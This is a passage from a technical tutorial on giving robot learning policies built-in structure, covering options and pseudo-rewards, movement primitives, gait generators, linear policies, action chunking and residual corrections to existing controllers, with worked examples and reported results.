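If the options replace the primitive actions, the estimate can fall straight to 5.9. Hauskrecht and colleagues plan only over the states where the agent crosses from one region to another, which makes the problem much smaller. In a building, the program would consider only the doorways. Computing each option's effects takes time, so this is most worthwhile when the designer has several related problems to solve with the same options.

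Jong and colleagues found a similar advantage in learning. They gave an agent only options in the three rooms without the goal and only primitive moves in the goal's room. It learned about as fast as the agent whose options excluded the goal's room, because it never had to consider primitive moves elsewhere. When they also gave it the options in the goal's room, it got stuck in the same way as before.

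### Rewards inside an option

A designer often knows where an option should end but not how to get there. The agent then has to learn the option's policy, which requires some measure of success. The designer can provide this measure with a pseudo-reward, which affects the option's training but is not part of the task's reward.

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, divides a task into a hierarchy of subtasks and learns a policy for each. The overall policy is hierarchically optimal if it has the highest return of all policies that fit the hierarchy. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

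Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes. It is in a room with a near door 3 steps away and a far door 5 steps away. The goal is 9 steps beyond the near door but 3 beyond the far one. If "leave the room" is a subtask that ends at either door, the best policy for that subtask is to use the near door, so the recursively optimal policy for the whole task has a total of −12. The hierarchically optimal policy uses the far door and has a total of −8.

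MAXQ is designed for recursive optimality because it simplifies learning. A robot that only has to leave the room can ignore everything outside it and use the same policy whatever the overall goal is. However, the robot also ignores which door would be better for reaching that goal.

Pseudo-rewards can correct this. If the subtask ends with −9 at the near door and −3 at the far one, the totals are again −12 and −8, and the robot learns to use the far door. But the designer has to know what each exit is worth. Hauskrecht and colleagues let the designer estimate these values, and a program computes the option's policy from them. They warn that if the estimates are wrong, the option can be arbitrarily far from optimal.

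Pseudo-rewards are therefore a form of reward shaping that applies only inside the option. In the checkpoint example, the designer could use the bonus as a pseudo-reward to train an option that ends at the checkpoint. The agent still chooses between options by the true reward alone, so it prefers the shortcut and has no reason to loop. It can ignore a badly designed option as long as it also has the primitive actions, but if the option is its only way to move, it has to take the longer route.

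The option itself may still behave badly. Suppose a robot can reach a door in 4 steps through mud or in 6 steps around it, and the goal, which gives a reward of 10, is 3 steps beyond the door. Steps 2 and 3 of the muddy route each give a reward of −1. With a discount rate of 0.9, the muddy route has a return of $0.9^6 \times 10 - 0.9 - 0.81 \approx 3.60$, and the clean route has a return of $0.9^8 \times 10 \approx 4.30$. An option trained only to reach the door as quickly as possible will take the robot through the mud every time.

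One solution is to use a reward-respecting subtask, in which the option maximises the task's own rewards along the way plus a value for the state where it stops. The door is worth $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$, so the muddy route scores $0.9^4 \times 8.1 - 1.71 \approx 3.60$ and the clean one $0.9^6 \times 8.1 \approx 4.30$, exactly as in the full task. The option now learns to walk around the mud. However, the designer can still get the stopping value wrong. If they set the door's value above about 13.7, the option goes through the mud again.

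### Skills with adjustable settings

In robotics, the designer often writes the option's policy directly. Hauskrecht and colleagues mention hallway navigation and grasping as behaviours a programmer might supply. Such skills are more useful if the learner can adjust them. For example, a grasping skill might let the learner choose a position and an angle, then move the hand above the position, lower it, close the fingers and lift. If the learner makes 20 decisions a second, a six-second grasp takes 120 decisions without the skill. With the skill, the learner makes one decision, in which it chooses three numbers for the position and one for the angle.

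Two robot-learning methods from 2021 differ in whether hand-written skills replace the robot's basic actions or are added to them. RAPS replaces the basic actions with a library of skills, and the policy chooses a skill and sets its parameters. MAPLE adds skills such as grasping and pushing but keeps a small basic movement among the choices.

The settings determine what the robot can do. If the grasping skill always approaches from above, no position or angle will let the robot pick up a cup from a low shelf, so a robot with only this skill can never earn the reward for that task. As in the doorway problem, a robot that also has small movements could in principle reach the cup, but it would have to find a long sequence of them by chance, and each use of the grasping skill would move its arm away. Adding the direction of approach as another setting would work better, though the policy would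 then have more to learn.

A policy may also waste many attempts grasping at empty space. A bonus for each grasp near an object would encourage the same kind of loop as the checkpoint bonus, so it is safer to limit the grasping skill to positions near objects the camera has detected. This restriction fails if the camera misses the object the robot needs.

A long skill also needs a rule for when to stop. If the cup slips after two seconds and the skill keeps running, the robot spends the next four seconds lifting an empty hand. The designer can have the skill end as soon as the fingers close completely, with nothing between them, so that the policy can choose again.

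### Setting start sets and keeping primitive actions

An option's start set should contain only the states from which the option's destination is likely to be useful. If the designer knows roughly where the goal is, options that lead away from the goal should not start near it. If the goal's location is unknown, the designer can withhold the options until the agent has reached the goal several times.

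A useful check before training is to run a random agent with and without the options and count how often it reaches the goal in each case. This takes little time and would have exposed the problem in the four rooms. If the agent succeeds less often with the options, the designer can narrow their start sets, let them end earlier or remove those that never lead anywhere useful.

The primitive actions should stay available wherever the goal might be or the task needs precise movement. The designer can remove them from regions that the agent only has to cross, if the options include a good way across. If the designer can't be sure of that, keeping the primitive actions is better despite the slower learning, particularly when the agent will run for a long time and would incur any restriction loss at every step.

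The designer should also compare the finished agent with one that has no options but does have experience replay, multi-step rewards and a better exploration method. If both do equally well, the simpler agent is preferable, because it doesn't depend on the designer having chosen the right options.

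## Building the form of a movement into the policy

A grasping skill with a few adjustable settings fixes most of a movement in advance. A designer can do the same for a whole policy by choosing a formula that produces only one kind of motion, such as a smooth reach or a repeating step. The agent then learns the numbers in the formula.

### A reach that always ends at the goal

The best-known formula for a reach is the dynamic movement primitive. For a position $y$ that starts at $y_0$ and should end at a goal $g$, it is

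$$\tau^2\ddot y = \alpha\big[\beta(g-y) - \tau\dot y\big] + (g-y_0)\,f(x)$$

The part in square brackets works like the spring and damper of a PD controller, and $\tau$ sets the duration. Gutierrez, Cloud and Beksi (2026), in *Movement Primitives in Robotics*, a survey, give the usual choice $\beta = \alpha/4$, which brings the motion to rest quickly without overshooting. The forcing term $f$ bends this plain reach into another shape:

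$$f(x) = \frac{\sum_i \psi_i(x)\,w_i}{\sum_i \psi_i(x)}\,x, \qquad \tau\dot x = -a_x x$$

Each $\psi_i$ is a bell-shaped curve centred on one stage of the movement, and the learned weight $w_i$ sets how strongly the formula drives the movement at that stage. The phase $x$, which starts at 1 and decays towards 0, replaces time.

The motion converges to the goal whatever weights the agent learns. The fraction is an average of the weights, so its magnitude never exceeds that of the largest weight. Multiplying it by the decaying phase $x$ therefore shrinks the forcing term to zero, leaving only a damped spring centred on the goal. *A Reversible Dynamic Movement Primitive formulation* (2020) makes the same argument for a more general version, in which any function that vanishes by the end of the movement can replace the decaying phase.

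This guarantee covers where the motion ends but not when. Suppose a hand has to move 50 cm, with $\alpha = 25$ and $a_x = 4.6$, so that the phase falls to 0.01 by the planned end. If every weight is 1,000, the hand is still 8 cm past the goal at the planned end, and it needs the same amount of time again to come within a millimetre of the goal. The guarantee also applies only to the planned path, so an arm that meets a wall on the way will not reach the goal.

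An engineer can fit the weights to a single demonstration by computing the forcing term that would have produced the recorded motion and then running a regression. Reinforcement learning can adjust the weights afterwards.

The factor $(g-y_0)$ builds in the assumption that the whole movement should stretch in proportion to the distance covered. Suppose a person shows a robot how to lift a cup 10 cm over an obstacle and put it down 1 cm higher than it started. If the robot must then put the cup on a shelf 5 cm higher than the start, it lifts the cup 50 cm. If the shelf is 1 cm lower than the start, the hand dips 10 cm and hits the table. If the shelf is at the same height as the start, the forcing term is multiplied by zero and the cup doesn't rise at all. Gutierrez and colleagues describe a later version that removes the factor from the forcing term, so the height of the lift no longer depends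 on where the movement ends.

### Seventy numbers instead of 1,400

With ten weights for each of seven joints, the learner has to find 70 numbers. If it instead chose a target for every joint 50 times a second, it would have to find $7 \times 50 \times 4 = 1{,}400$ numbers for a four-second movement.

Having fewer parameters also makes exploration smoother. A random change to one weight produces a slightly different reach, whereas random changes to 1,400 separate targets mostly produce shaking.

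But the 70 numbers describe one movement, which the learner chooses before starting it. If someone moves the cup after one second, the hand still goes to the old place. The weights also cannot describe fine detail. Ten curves spread evenly over four seconds are 0.4 seconds apart, so they average out a tap that lasts a twentieth of a second.

Engineers can restore some ability to react by adding a term that depends on sensor readings, as *Learning Feedback Terms for Reactive Planning and Control* (2016) does. Spector and Zacksenhouse (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Skills Using Compliant Movement Primitives*, use such a term to insert pegs into holes. They design the free movement by hand, and a network learns only 38 numbers: two stiffness values and the 36 entries of a matrix that converts contact forces into shifts of the path. A steady contact force moves the resting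 point away from $g$. This helps when the hole is slightly away from its expected position, but the motion no longer has to end at the designer's goal.

### Learning how much a movement may vary

A probabilistic movement primitive stores a range of shapes, whereas a dynamic movement primitive stores only one. The engineer collects several demonstrations, fits weights $w$ to each, and records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the weights. The position at time $t$ is $y_t = \psi_t^\top w$ plus a little noise, where $\psi_t$ holds the values of the bell-shaped curves at that time.

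To make the hand pass through a chosen point $y^*$, the engineer conditions the distribution on it. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, the new mean is

$$\mu' = \mu + \Sigma\psi_t\,\frac{y^* - \psi_t^\top\mu}{\psi_t^\top\Sigma\psi_t + \sigma^2}$$

Suppose the demonstrated heights average 20 cm halfway through, with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and 10 cm at the end, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The correlation between the two is 0.5. If we ignore the noise, asking for 24 cm halfway also raises the expected final height to 11 cm, in line with the demonstrations. Asking for 40 cm raises it to 15 cm, five standard deviations from the average demonstration. The formula returns an answer in both cases, so the engineer has to check how far a request lies from the data. The method also has no spring to guarantee the end point, although the engineer can condition on the end point too.

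A policy can also cover more situations by combining several primitives. Gutierrez and colleagues describe a table-tennis robot with a library of strokes. A separate network used the time and place of the coming hit to set how much of each stroke to mix in.

### Gaits with a built-in rhythm

For walking, the phase should cycle instead of decaying. *Robot Control based on Motor Primitives* (2023) explains that the rhythmic version of a dynamic movement primitive keeps the spring and damper but changes the phase and the forcing term. Many walking robots use a simpler generator that moves each leg along a fixed kind of loop.

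Iscen, Caluwaerts and colleagues (2019), in *Policies Modulating Trajectory Generators*, let a policy adjust such a generator while the robot walks. The phase advances by

$$\phi_t = \phi_{t-1} + 2\pi f\,\Delta t \pmod{2\pi}$$

and each leg swings and extends along sine-like curves, with a fixed phase difference between legs. At every step, the policy sets the frequency $f$, the length of the stride and the walking height. It also adds a correction to each of the eight leg commands. Its inputs are four measurements of the body's tilt and rotation, the desired speed, and the phase, written as a sine and a cosine. A linear policy therefore has $7 \times 11 = 77$ numbers to learn.

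The reward depended only on how closely a simulated four-legged robot matched a target speed, which rose from 0 to 0.4 metres per second and fell again, while random pushes disturbed the robot. The reward did not include strides or foot height, so the policy could not gain anything by lifting the robot's feet in place. The generator alone did not move the robot forward. With the fastest settings, the linear policy learned the task in under 1,000 attempts of at most 25 seconds each, or less than seven hours of simulated walking.

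Without the generator, the same learning algorithms produced policies that walked but could not keep up with the changing speed. This comparison overstates the value of the gait's shape, because removing the generator also removed the phase signal, the policy's only form of memory. Iscen and colleagues separated the two effects in a smaller task, where a point had to trace a distorted figure of eight. An ordinary policy failed, adding a clock helped, and a policy with a figure-of-eight generator did best.

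All the slow-walking policies worked on the real robot. At speeds of up to 0.8 metres per second, most runs succeeded despite some slipping. Iscen and colleagues also tried a rough generator for bounding, in which the front and back legs alternate, but the corrections from the most stable policies largely overrode it.

The three settings reflect the designer's assumptions. They do not include how high a foot rises during a step, so a robot can clear a higher kerb only through the corrections. *How does the structure embedded in learning policy affect learning quadruped locomotion?* (2020) includes a stricter design, in which the policy learns only how to scale a hand-tuned leg path to the desired speed. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolutionary Trajectory Generator* (2021) argues that hand-designed generators cannot adapt to their surroundings, and uses an evolutionary search to shape the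 generator instead.

A central pattern generator, which engineers model on circuits in animals' spinal cords, replaces the fixed differences between legs with a pull towards them. For two legs that should alternate, the phase of the first follows

$$\dot\theta_1 = 2\pi f + k\sin(\theta_2 - \theta_1 - \pi)$$

If the first leg falls behind, the sine becomes positive and the leg speeds up until the two alternate again. A learned policy can set the frequencies and amplitudes, as in CPG-RL, which *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) describes. That paper's own controller uses one network to choose both the repeating waveform and the weights of a second network that responds to feedback. The paper also cites evidence that oscillators without feedback can be effective baselines, so a designer should test how well the generator walks on its own before crediting the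 learning.

### A new primitive every few steps

In *Neural Dynamic Policies for End-to-End Sensorimotor Learning*, Bahl, Mukadam and colleagues (2020) make the primitive a layer of a neural network. The network takes an image or other sensor readings as input and outputs the primitive's weights and goal. A program then solves the equation of motion in small steps to obtain the robot's commands. Each step is differentiable, so training can pass errors back through the equation to the network.

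They first trained policies to imitate expert behaviour in simulation. The success rates were:

| Task | Plain network | Neural dynamic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Throwing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Picking up | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Pushing | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Soccer | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Opening a tap | 0.53 | 0.79 |

The difference in throwing is smaller than the reported spread of about 0.25 on each figure, but the loss in picking up is well outside it. The structure helped most with handwriting, where the robot had to trace a digit from its image. The average error on new images was 0.74, against 10.59 for a plain network. Pen strokes are smooth curves, which the formula represents well.

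In the reinforcement learning experiments, the policy chose a new primitive every five steps. On most tasks it learned faster or performed better than the same algorithm without primitives, though the plain algorithm had better final performance on soccer. Bahl and colleagues also tested a policy that output five ordinary actions at a time. It did well on some tasks but failed completely on others, including picking up, so choosing several actions at once does not explain the whole gain. Learning the shape of the movement also mattered, since policies that learned only the goal, with the forcing term set to zero, needed much more training.

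Frequent replanning restores the ability to react but loses the original guarantee that the whole motion will settle at a goal. Each short piece moves towards its own goal, but the network can change that goal every five steps.

### Policies that are only a matrix

A linear policy computes the action by multiplying the state by a matrix, $a = Mx$. It has no built-in form for a reach or a step, but it still strongly restricts how the agent can act. If the only input is the distance to an obstacle, a policy that turns hard at 10 cm must turn ten times harder at one metre.

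Mania, Guy and Recht trained such policies on standard simulated walkers in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018). Their method makes a small random change to the matrix, runs the policy with that change and its opposite, and moves the matrix towards whichever earned more reward. It also rescales the states and the size of each update. The table compares average rewards after equal numbers of steps, using published results for SAC, the neural-network method from the robot-arm comparison.

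| Simulated robot | Steps (millions) | Linear policy | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 3,306 | about 3,000 |
| Two-legged walker | 5 | 4,205 | about 3,500 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 10 | 2,072 | about 2,500 |
| Half-cheetah | 10 | 5,024 | about 11,500 |

On a humanoid, the best linear policy scored 11,600, more than any result Mania and colleagues had found in the literature. But over 100 random seeds, only about 70 per cent of runs succeeded on most tasks, and only 20 per cent did on the two-legged walker.

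The half-cheetah result looks like a restriction loss, since the best linear policy from any setting earned only 6,722. The search could also have failed to find a better linear policy. Training a linear policy with a different algorithm would help distinguish these explanations.

A badly chosen reward still led to unwanted behavior in policies of this simple form. The humanoid earned 5 points for each step it stayed up, so standing still for 1,000 steps earned nearly 5,000. The search kept finding policies that made it stand still until Mania and colleagues removed this bonus during training. Even then, some humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

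These results may be due more to the tests than to the strengths of linear policies. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that the benchmarks reward policies more for exploiting the simulator's approximations than for learning a reasonable way to walk. A linear policy is therefore worth trying as a simple baseline, but it may not control a real robot.

### Whole episodes and short chunks

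A learner can also treat an entire episode as one decision. It observes the starting situation and outputs the parameters of a primitive, and the robot then carries out the movement. In the simplest version, the learner receives one total return for all 70 parameters and cannot tell which part of the movement produced it.

*SEAR* (Nagy, Celik and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, TOP-ERL, that addresses this. TOP-ERL still generates the whole episode's actions at once, but then cuts the trajectory into segments. A value network learns from the rewards after the first action of a segment, after the first two, and so on.

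Action chunking is a looser alternative that first became popular in imitation learning. The policy outputs the next $h$ actions, the robot executes them, and the policy then receives a new observation. No formula restricts the chunk's shape, so it can contain any sequence of actions. The designer builds in the assumption that the robot can safely act for $h$ steps without using new information.

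Chunks can help exploration because the actions within each chunk are coordinated. A hand that moves 1 cm left or right at random on each of 200 steps typically ends about 14 cm from where it started. If it keeps each random direction for ten steps, it typically ends about 45 cm away.

Like options, chunks also let a single update carry rewards back over several steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (Li, Zhou and Levine, 2025) estimates the value of a whole chunk much as Q-learning estimates the value of an option. Ordinary multi-step learning credits all the rewards to the first action, so if an old recording shows a good reach followed by a clumsy drop, the drop lowers the estimated value of the reach. With chunks, the value is assigned to the complete sequence, including the drop.

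The robots learned from recorded data for a million steps and then practised for another million, on 25 simulated manipulation tasks that gave reward only for success. The policy sampled several chunks of actions from a model of the recordings and executed the one with the highest estimated value. It succeeded 86 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for the same method without chunks and 67 per cent for the best other method. Adding chunks to that other method without keeping the policy close to the recordings lowered its score to 61 per cent, so chunks were not enough by themselves.

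Performance depends heavily on the length of the chunk. On one group of tasks, it improved as chunks grew to ten actions. With chunks of 25, the robots learned faster at first but ended with lower performance, and with 50 they never succeeded. Li, Zhou and Levine suspect that long chunks either make the robots react too slowly or are too hard to predict.

A subtler problem is that the learner can overestimate a chunk's value when the recordings come from someone who was reacting to events. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, 2025) analyses the resulting errors. Suppose a cube slides left or right at random just after a reach begins, and a human demonstrator watches it and follows. Every recorded reach succeeds, whether left or right, so the learner gives both chunks a value of 1. But a robot that commits to either one in advance will miss half the time.

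Their remedy is to estimate values for long chunks while the policy outputs shorter ones, as short as a single action. This beat earlier methods on the six hardest environments of a benchmark for learning from recorded data. Nagy and colleagues reach a similar arrangement for robots that learn without recorded data. During training, their robot executes a random part of each chunk before choosing again, so the policy practices in many more states. After training, the robot can replan more often. On the 20 hardest of 50 simulated manipulation tasks, its success rate was more than 20 percentage points above that of earlier methods.

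These later designs use the chunk mainly as an aid to learning. If the finished policy chooses again at every step, the assumption that it can ignore new information no longer limits what the robot can do.

### Signs that the form is wrong

An error that stays flat as demonstrations are added suggests that the formula cannot produce the right motion. Suppose a primitive misses by 12 mm after 10 demonstrations and by 11 mm after both 100 and 1,000, while a plain network's error falls from 40 to 15 to 4 mm. More demonstrations will not help the primitive, but the engineer can look for the cause by fitting it to one successful motion with 10, 20 and 40 weights per joint. If the error falls, the primitive had too few weights; otherwise the problem is elsewhere in the formula, such as in the factor that stretched the cup's path.

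If the robot succeeds only near the demonstrated motion, the result is harder to interpret. The engineer can move the goal away in small steps until the robot starts to fail, then retrain it at that distance. If the retrained robot succeeds, the form was adequate and the old weights didn't generalize to that distance. If it fails while a less restricted policy succeeds, the form is probably the cause.

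Two other warning signs are corrections that overwhelm the generator, as they did in the bounding robot, and a robot that succeeds only when nothing around it moves. Shifting the target halfway through a test movement shows whether the policy can react at all. Repeating the test with shorter chunks or more frequent replanning shows how much the delay in reacting hurts performance.

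## Learning a correction to an existing controller

Many robots already have a controller that nearly works. It may be a simple formula, a motion planner or a network that imitates human demonstrations. Instead of replacing this base controller, an engineer can train a second policy to adjust its output:

$$a = \pi_0(s) + b\,f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\pi_0(s)$ is the base controller's action in state $s$, and $f_\theta$ is the residual policy, a learned network with outputs between −1 and 1. The number $b$ is the largest correction allowed in each direction. The robot executes the sum of the base action and the correction.

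### The same reward in a changed environment

The learner treats the base controller as part of its environment. If the learner outputs a correction $u$, the robot reaches its next state $s'$ with probability

$$T'(s' \mid s, u) = T(s' \mid s,\, \pi_0(s) + u)$$

where $T$ describes the original environment. An output of zero now means "do what the base does". The reward for finishing the task is unchanged, so any standard learning algorithm for continuous actions can train the correction.

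The reward stays the same only if the program computes it from the executed action. Suppose a task has an energy penalty equal to the square of the command, and the base controller commands 3 where 1 would be enough. A correction of −2 reduces the penalty from 9 to 1. If the program mistakenly computes the penalty from the correction alone, that correction gets a penalty of 4 and a correction of 0 gets none, so the reward favors leaving the wasteful command unchanged.

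### How far the correction can reach

With an unbounded correction, the learner can output the desired action minus the base controller's action, so the robot can follow any policy and the restriction loss is zero. In practice, the range of the network's output may impose a bound that the designer didn't intend. If commands and corrections both range from −1 to 1, the learner can lower a base command of 1 only as far as 0, so it cannot reverse the command.

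Bounding the correction limits how far the robot can depart from the base controller's behaviour. Suppose the base controller lowers a peg 5 mm from the centre of a hole, and the peg goes in only if it is within 1 mm of the centre. If the correction can move the peg by at most 3 mm, the peg stays at least 2 mm from the centre, so every available policy fails and the restriction loss is the full value of the task.

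A bound of 6 mm makes success possible, but it doubles the range of corrections in each of three directions, so the learner has eight times the volume to explore. If we ignore height, a random correction lines the peg up to within 1 mm in both sideways directions one time in 36. With a bound of 10 mm, the chance falls to one in 100.

The width of the band also depends on how strongly the base controller pulls the hand back. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019) adds a correction to a controller that commands $-k(x - x^*)$, where $x$ is the hand's position and $x^*$ its target. If the hand moves by the commanded amount at each step, a steady correction $u$ holds it at a distance of $u/k$ from the target. The paper uses a gain $k$ of 1 sideways and 0.3 vertically. A steady 3 mm correction moves the resting point by 3 mm with a gain of 1 and by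 10 mm with a gain of 0.3, which is more than enough to reach the hole in the example.

### A recipe for training

Training usually starts with the correction at zero. *Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) sets the weights in the network's last layer to zero, so the robot begins with the base controller's behaviour. The earlier layers keep their random starting values, which lets the network learn different corrections for different states. In a peg-insertion experiment in *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026), training took 8 minutes with a zero start and 16 without it, and both versions reached 100 per cent success.

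In the second step, Silver and colleagues train only the critic, a network that estimates the return from each action, until its error falls below a threshold. The learner changes its policy towards actions with high estimates, so an untrained critic can ruin a good policy in the first few updates. Even with this step, success rates dropped early in training before recovering. A stricter threshold reduced the drop but hardly changed the total training time.

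Engineers can also introduce the correction gradually. Policy Decorator sets a fixed bound on the correction and uses it more often as training continues. Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, had to tune both the bound and the schedule when they tested this method, trying bounds from 0.05 to 0.5 and schedules from 400,000 to a million steps. An engineer could instead widen the bound during training. In the peg example, though, the engineer could not wait for the success rate to rise before widening a 3 mm bound, because the learner would never succeed with that bound.

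The learner should usually receive the base controller's action as an input. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020), in which a human operator takes the place of the base controller, adds the operator's action to the state. This input is essential when the base controller behaves randomly. If the controller sometimes steers left around a post and sometimes right, a suitable correction depends on which way it is about to steer.

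The critic needs the same information. Dodeja and colleagues compared a critic that saw only the correction with one that saw the sum of the correction and the base controller's action. Both worked with a predictable base, but only the critic that saw the sum worked with a random one. The sum is a convenient input because the robot moves the same way whether the base supplies 2 and the learner 1, or the reverse.

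It is less clear whether the critic needs the sum of the two actions as input. *RFS* (Su, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) reports no successful grasps on a real robot when the critic was given the two actions separately, while a critic given their sum worked well. But *Touch begins where vision ends* (Zhao, Haldar and colleagues, 2025) also kept the actions separate, and its policies succeeded in at least nine of ten trials. The two studies used different training methods, which may explain the difference.

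### The first experiments

Two groups introduced the method for robots independently in 2018. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) had a real robot arm insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. A hand-made controller could move the arm to the gap but did not account for contact with the blocks. When the blocks were straight, the controller succeeded in all 20 trials, both alone and with a learned correction. When the blocks started at different angles, it succeeded in 2 of 20 trials alone and 15 of 20 with the correction, because the robot had learned to nudge the blocks into place. Training took about 8,000 samples, or three hours.

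Johannink and colleagues argue that writing a shaped reward that produces a good policy can be as hard as writing the policy itself. Their method lets the designer put knowledge in the reward or in the existing controller, and they used both. The reward penalised distance from the goal at every step, and it also penalised tilting the standing blocks.

Silver and colleagues used a reward of 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere in five of their six simulated tasks. These are approximate success rates on those five, in per cent:

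| Task and flaw in the base | Base alone | With correction | Learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block, with a crude planner | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Pushing a block more slippery than expected | 45 | 100 | 100 |
| Picking up and placing, with badly tuned gains | 50 | 100 | 100, with nearly ten times the training |
| Dragging a block with a hook, with noisy sensors | 15 | 80 | Failed |
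| Dragging varied objects over hidden bumps | 55 | Just under 80 | Failed |

They also tested whether the base controller helped only by leading the learner to useful states. They let it choose some of the actions during training, but the learner had to produce complete actions rather than corrections. This agent usually did better than one that learned from scratch and worse than one that learned a correction. With noisy sensors, it barely succeeded even after five million steps. Learning to correct an action can therefore be easier than learning the whole action, even when both learners have access to the same base controller.

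### Correcting policies that imitate people

Engineers now often start from an imitation policy instead of a hand-written formula. An early example, *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), trains a network to copy demonstrations and then freezes it. The residual policy receives the frozen network's action and internal visual features, and earns a reward of 1 for completing the task. Freezing the imitation network avoids retraining a large network, which takes a lot of compute and can be unstable.

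Later methods adapt this idea to newer imitation policies. ResiP adds a correction at every step to a base policy that outputs a chunk of several actions at once, so the robot can react partway through the chunk. Policy Decorator limits the size of the correction. ResFiT reuses the demonstrations while training the correction and can control real robots with many joints.

Corrections can make an imitation policy much more precise. Zhao and colleagues collected 32 demonstrations per task and trained a correction for 45 minutes on a real robot. Out of 10 attempts, successes rose from 7 to 9 for plugging into a socket, from 4 to 9 for inserting a USB plug, from 5 to 10 for swiping a card, and from 5 to 9 for putting a key in a lock. The reward again included the distance from the goal, so the robot did not learn from success alone.

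The existing controller can also be a motion planner. *DynaForge* (Jin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a planner to move a simulated arm through open space and turned on the learned correction only when the arm had to respond to moving objects or contact. Average success on nine tasks rose from 41 to 78 per cent, but success at picking up and inserting a peg rose only from 8 to 28 per cent. The reward gave partial credit for completing stages of the task.

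Dodeja and colleagues let the base policy's uncertainty decide when to use the correction. They measured uncertainty by the distance from the current state to the nearest demonstrated state, or by the disagreement among several imitation policies. The robot uses the correction only when uncertainty is at least

$$\tau = U e^{-n/d}$$

where $n$ is the number of training steps so far, $U$ is the starting threshold and $d$ sets how quickly it falls. With $d = 200{,}000$, the threshold halves about every 139,000 steps. The learner therefore begins where the base is unsure and gradually gains influence everywhere.

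In simulation, this method beat or matched the alternatives on all the main tasks and avoided some of the early loss of performance that an unrestricted learner can cause. On a task with camera images, ordinary residual learning soon fell to 0 per cent success before recovering. But when Dodeja and colleagues kept the threshold constant, the learner could not improve much on the base, because it could never change an action the base was confident about. Confidence was also a poor guide when the base had learned from recordings of undirected play, because the policies could be confident and wrong. On those tasks, the distance measure gave no improvement over the base, and disagreement among policies worked better.

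### Steering through the input noise

Some imitation policies turn random noise into actions. A flow-matching policy, for example, starts with a random vector and moves it in small steps towards an action that resembles the demonstrations. Different starting vectors can produce different ways of doing the task.

A learner can choose the starting vector instead of correcting the final action, which lets it select among behaviours the controller has already learned. If some demonstrators passed a post on the left and others on the right, a suitable starting vector can send the robot left instead of right, a change too large for a small correction. But if every demonstrator aimed 5 mm to one side of a hole, there may be no starting vector that produces an accurate insertion. A correction to the final action can make that small change, even though the demonstrations do not contain it.

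Su and colleagues combine the two in RFS, which learns both a starting vector and a correction. They trained base policies on about 400 demonstrations per task for a simulated arm with a multi-fingered hand. They compared RFS with DSRL, which chooses only the noise, and with two methods that learn only a correction. These are success rates in per cent:

| Method | Pick and place | Push, then grasp | Stacking | Average of six tasks |
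|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 37 | 13 | 6 | 25 |
| Policy Decorator (correction) | 31 | 18 | 0 | 29 |
| ResiP (correction) | 57 | 17 | 67 | 43 |
| DSRL (noise) | 69 | 43 | 14 | 48 |
| RFS (both) | 94 | 72 | 95 | 86 |

DSRL did better than ResiP when the robot had to push an object before grasping it, and much worse at stacking, which requires precision. This fits the difference between the two methods. However, Su and colleagues tested the competing methods themselves, and the inventors of those methods might have tuned them better.

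On a real robot, Su and colleagues used 50 human corrections to adapt policies trained in simulation. With unfamiliar objects, RFS succeeded at 70 per cent of pick-and-place trials, compared with 60 per cent for noise alone, 36 per cent for a correction alone and 40 per cent with no adaptation. For grasping, the figures were 74, 48, 45 and 30 per cent, in the same order. The advantage was smaller with familiar objects, where RFS and the correction alone both succeeded at 80 per cent of grasping trials, slightly less than a policy retrained on a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations.

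### Letting a person supply corrections

A learner may take a long time to find a useful correction by trial and error. In Res-HIL, a person can take over the robot during training. The program subtracts the base's action from the person's action and trains the residual policy to reproduce the difference. If the base moves 2 mm left and the person moves 3 mm right, the target correction is 5 mm right.

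Iavorskaia and colleagues began with 20 demonstrations per task and trained for 20 minutes on the easy peg task and 45 minutes on the others. The final success rates, in per cent, were:

| Method | Peg, easy | Peg, hard | Lid | Cable, two cameras | Cable, three cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 20 demonstrations | 36 | 28 | 44 | 46 | 70 |
| Imitation, 100 demonstrations | 84 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 92 |
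| Complete policy, with human help | 100 | 94 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| ResFiT, correction without human help | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Res-HIL, correction with human help | 100 | 96 | 100 | 88 | 100 |

Res-HIL outperformed a policy trained on five times as many demonstrations, but it also needed an operator during training. Collecting 100 demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes, so the two approaches took a similar amount of total time for most tasks.

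The ResFiT result is surprising because ResFiT used 100 demonstrations, and plain imitation with that many succeeded at least 60 per cent of the time. A simpler version of Res-HIL, without the zero start or the extra training signals, also ended up succeeding less often than its base policy on every task. Learning a correction can therefore make a working policy worse. The short training may be part of the reason, since a learner can get worse before it improves.

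Human help made the largest difference when the learner copied it directly. Without this copying, success on the easy peg task was 20 per cent after 30 minutes. Iavorskaia and colleagues also changed the reward, subtracting up to 0.05 for each of the three actions before a person intervened. Without this penalty, success reached 92 per cent instead of 100, and the robot needed help throughout training.

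The penalty slightly distorts the robot's incentives. It totals about 0.1 per intervention and applies to at most two interventions per attempt, while success earns 10. Its effect also depends on the operator's judgment. If the operator stops an unfamiliar motion that would have worked, the penalty makes the robot less likely to try it again.

### Handing control to the learner

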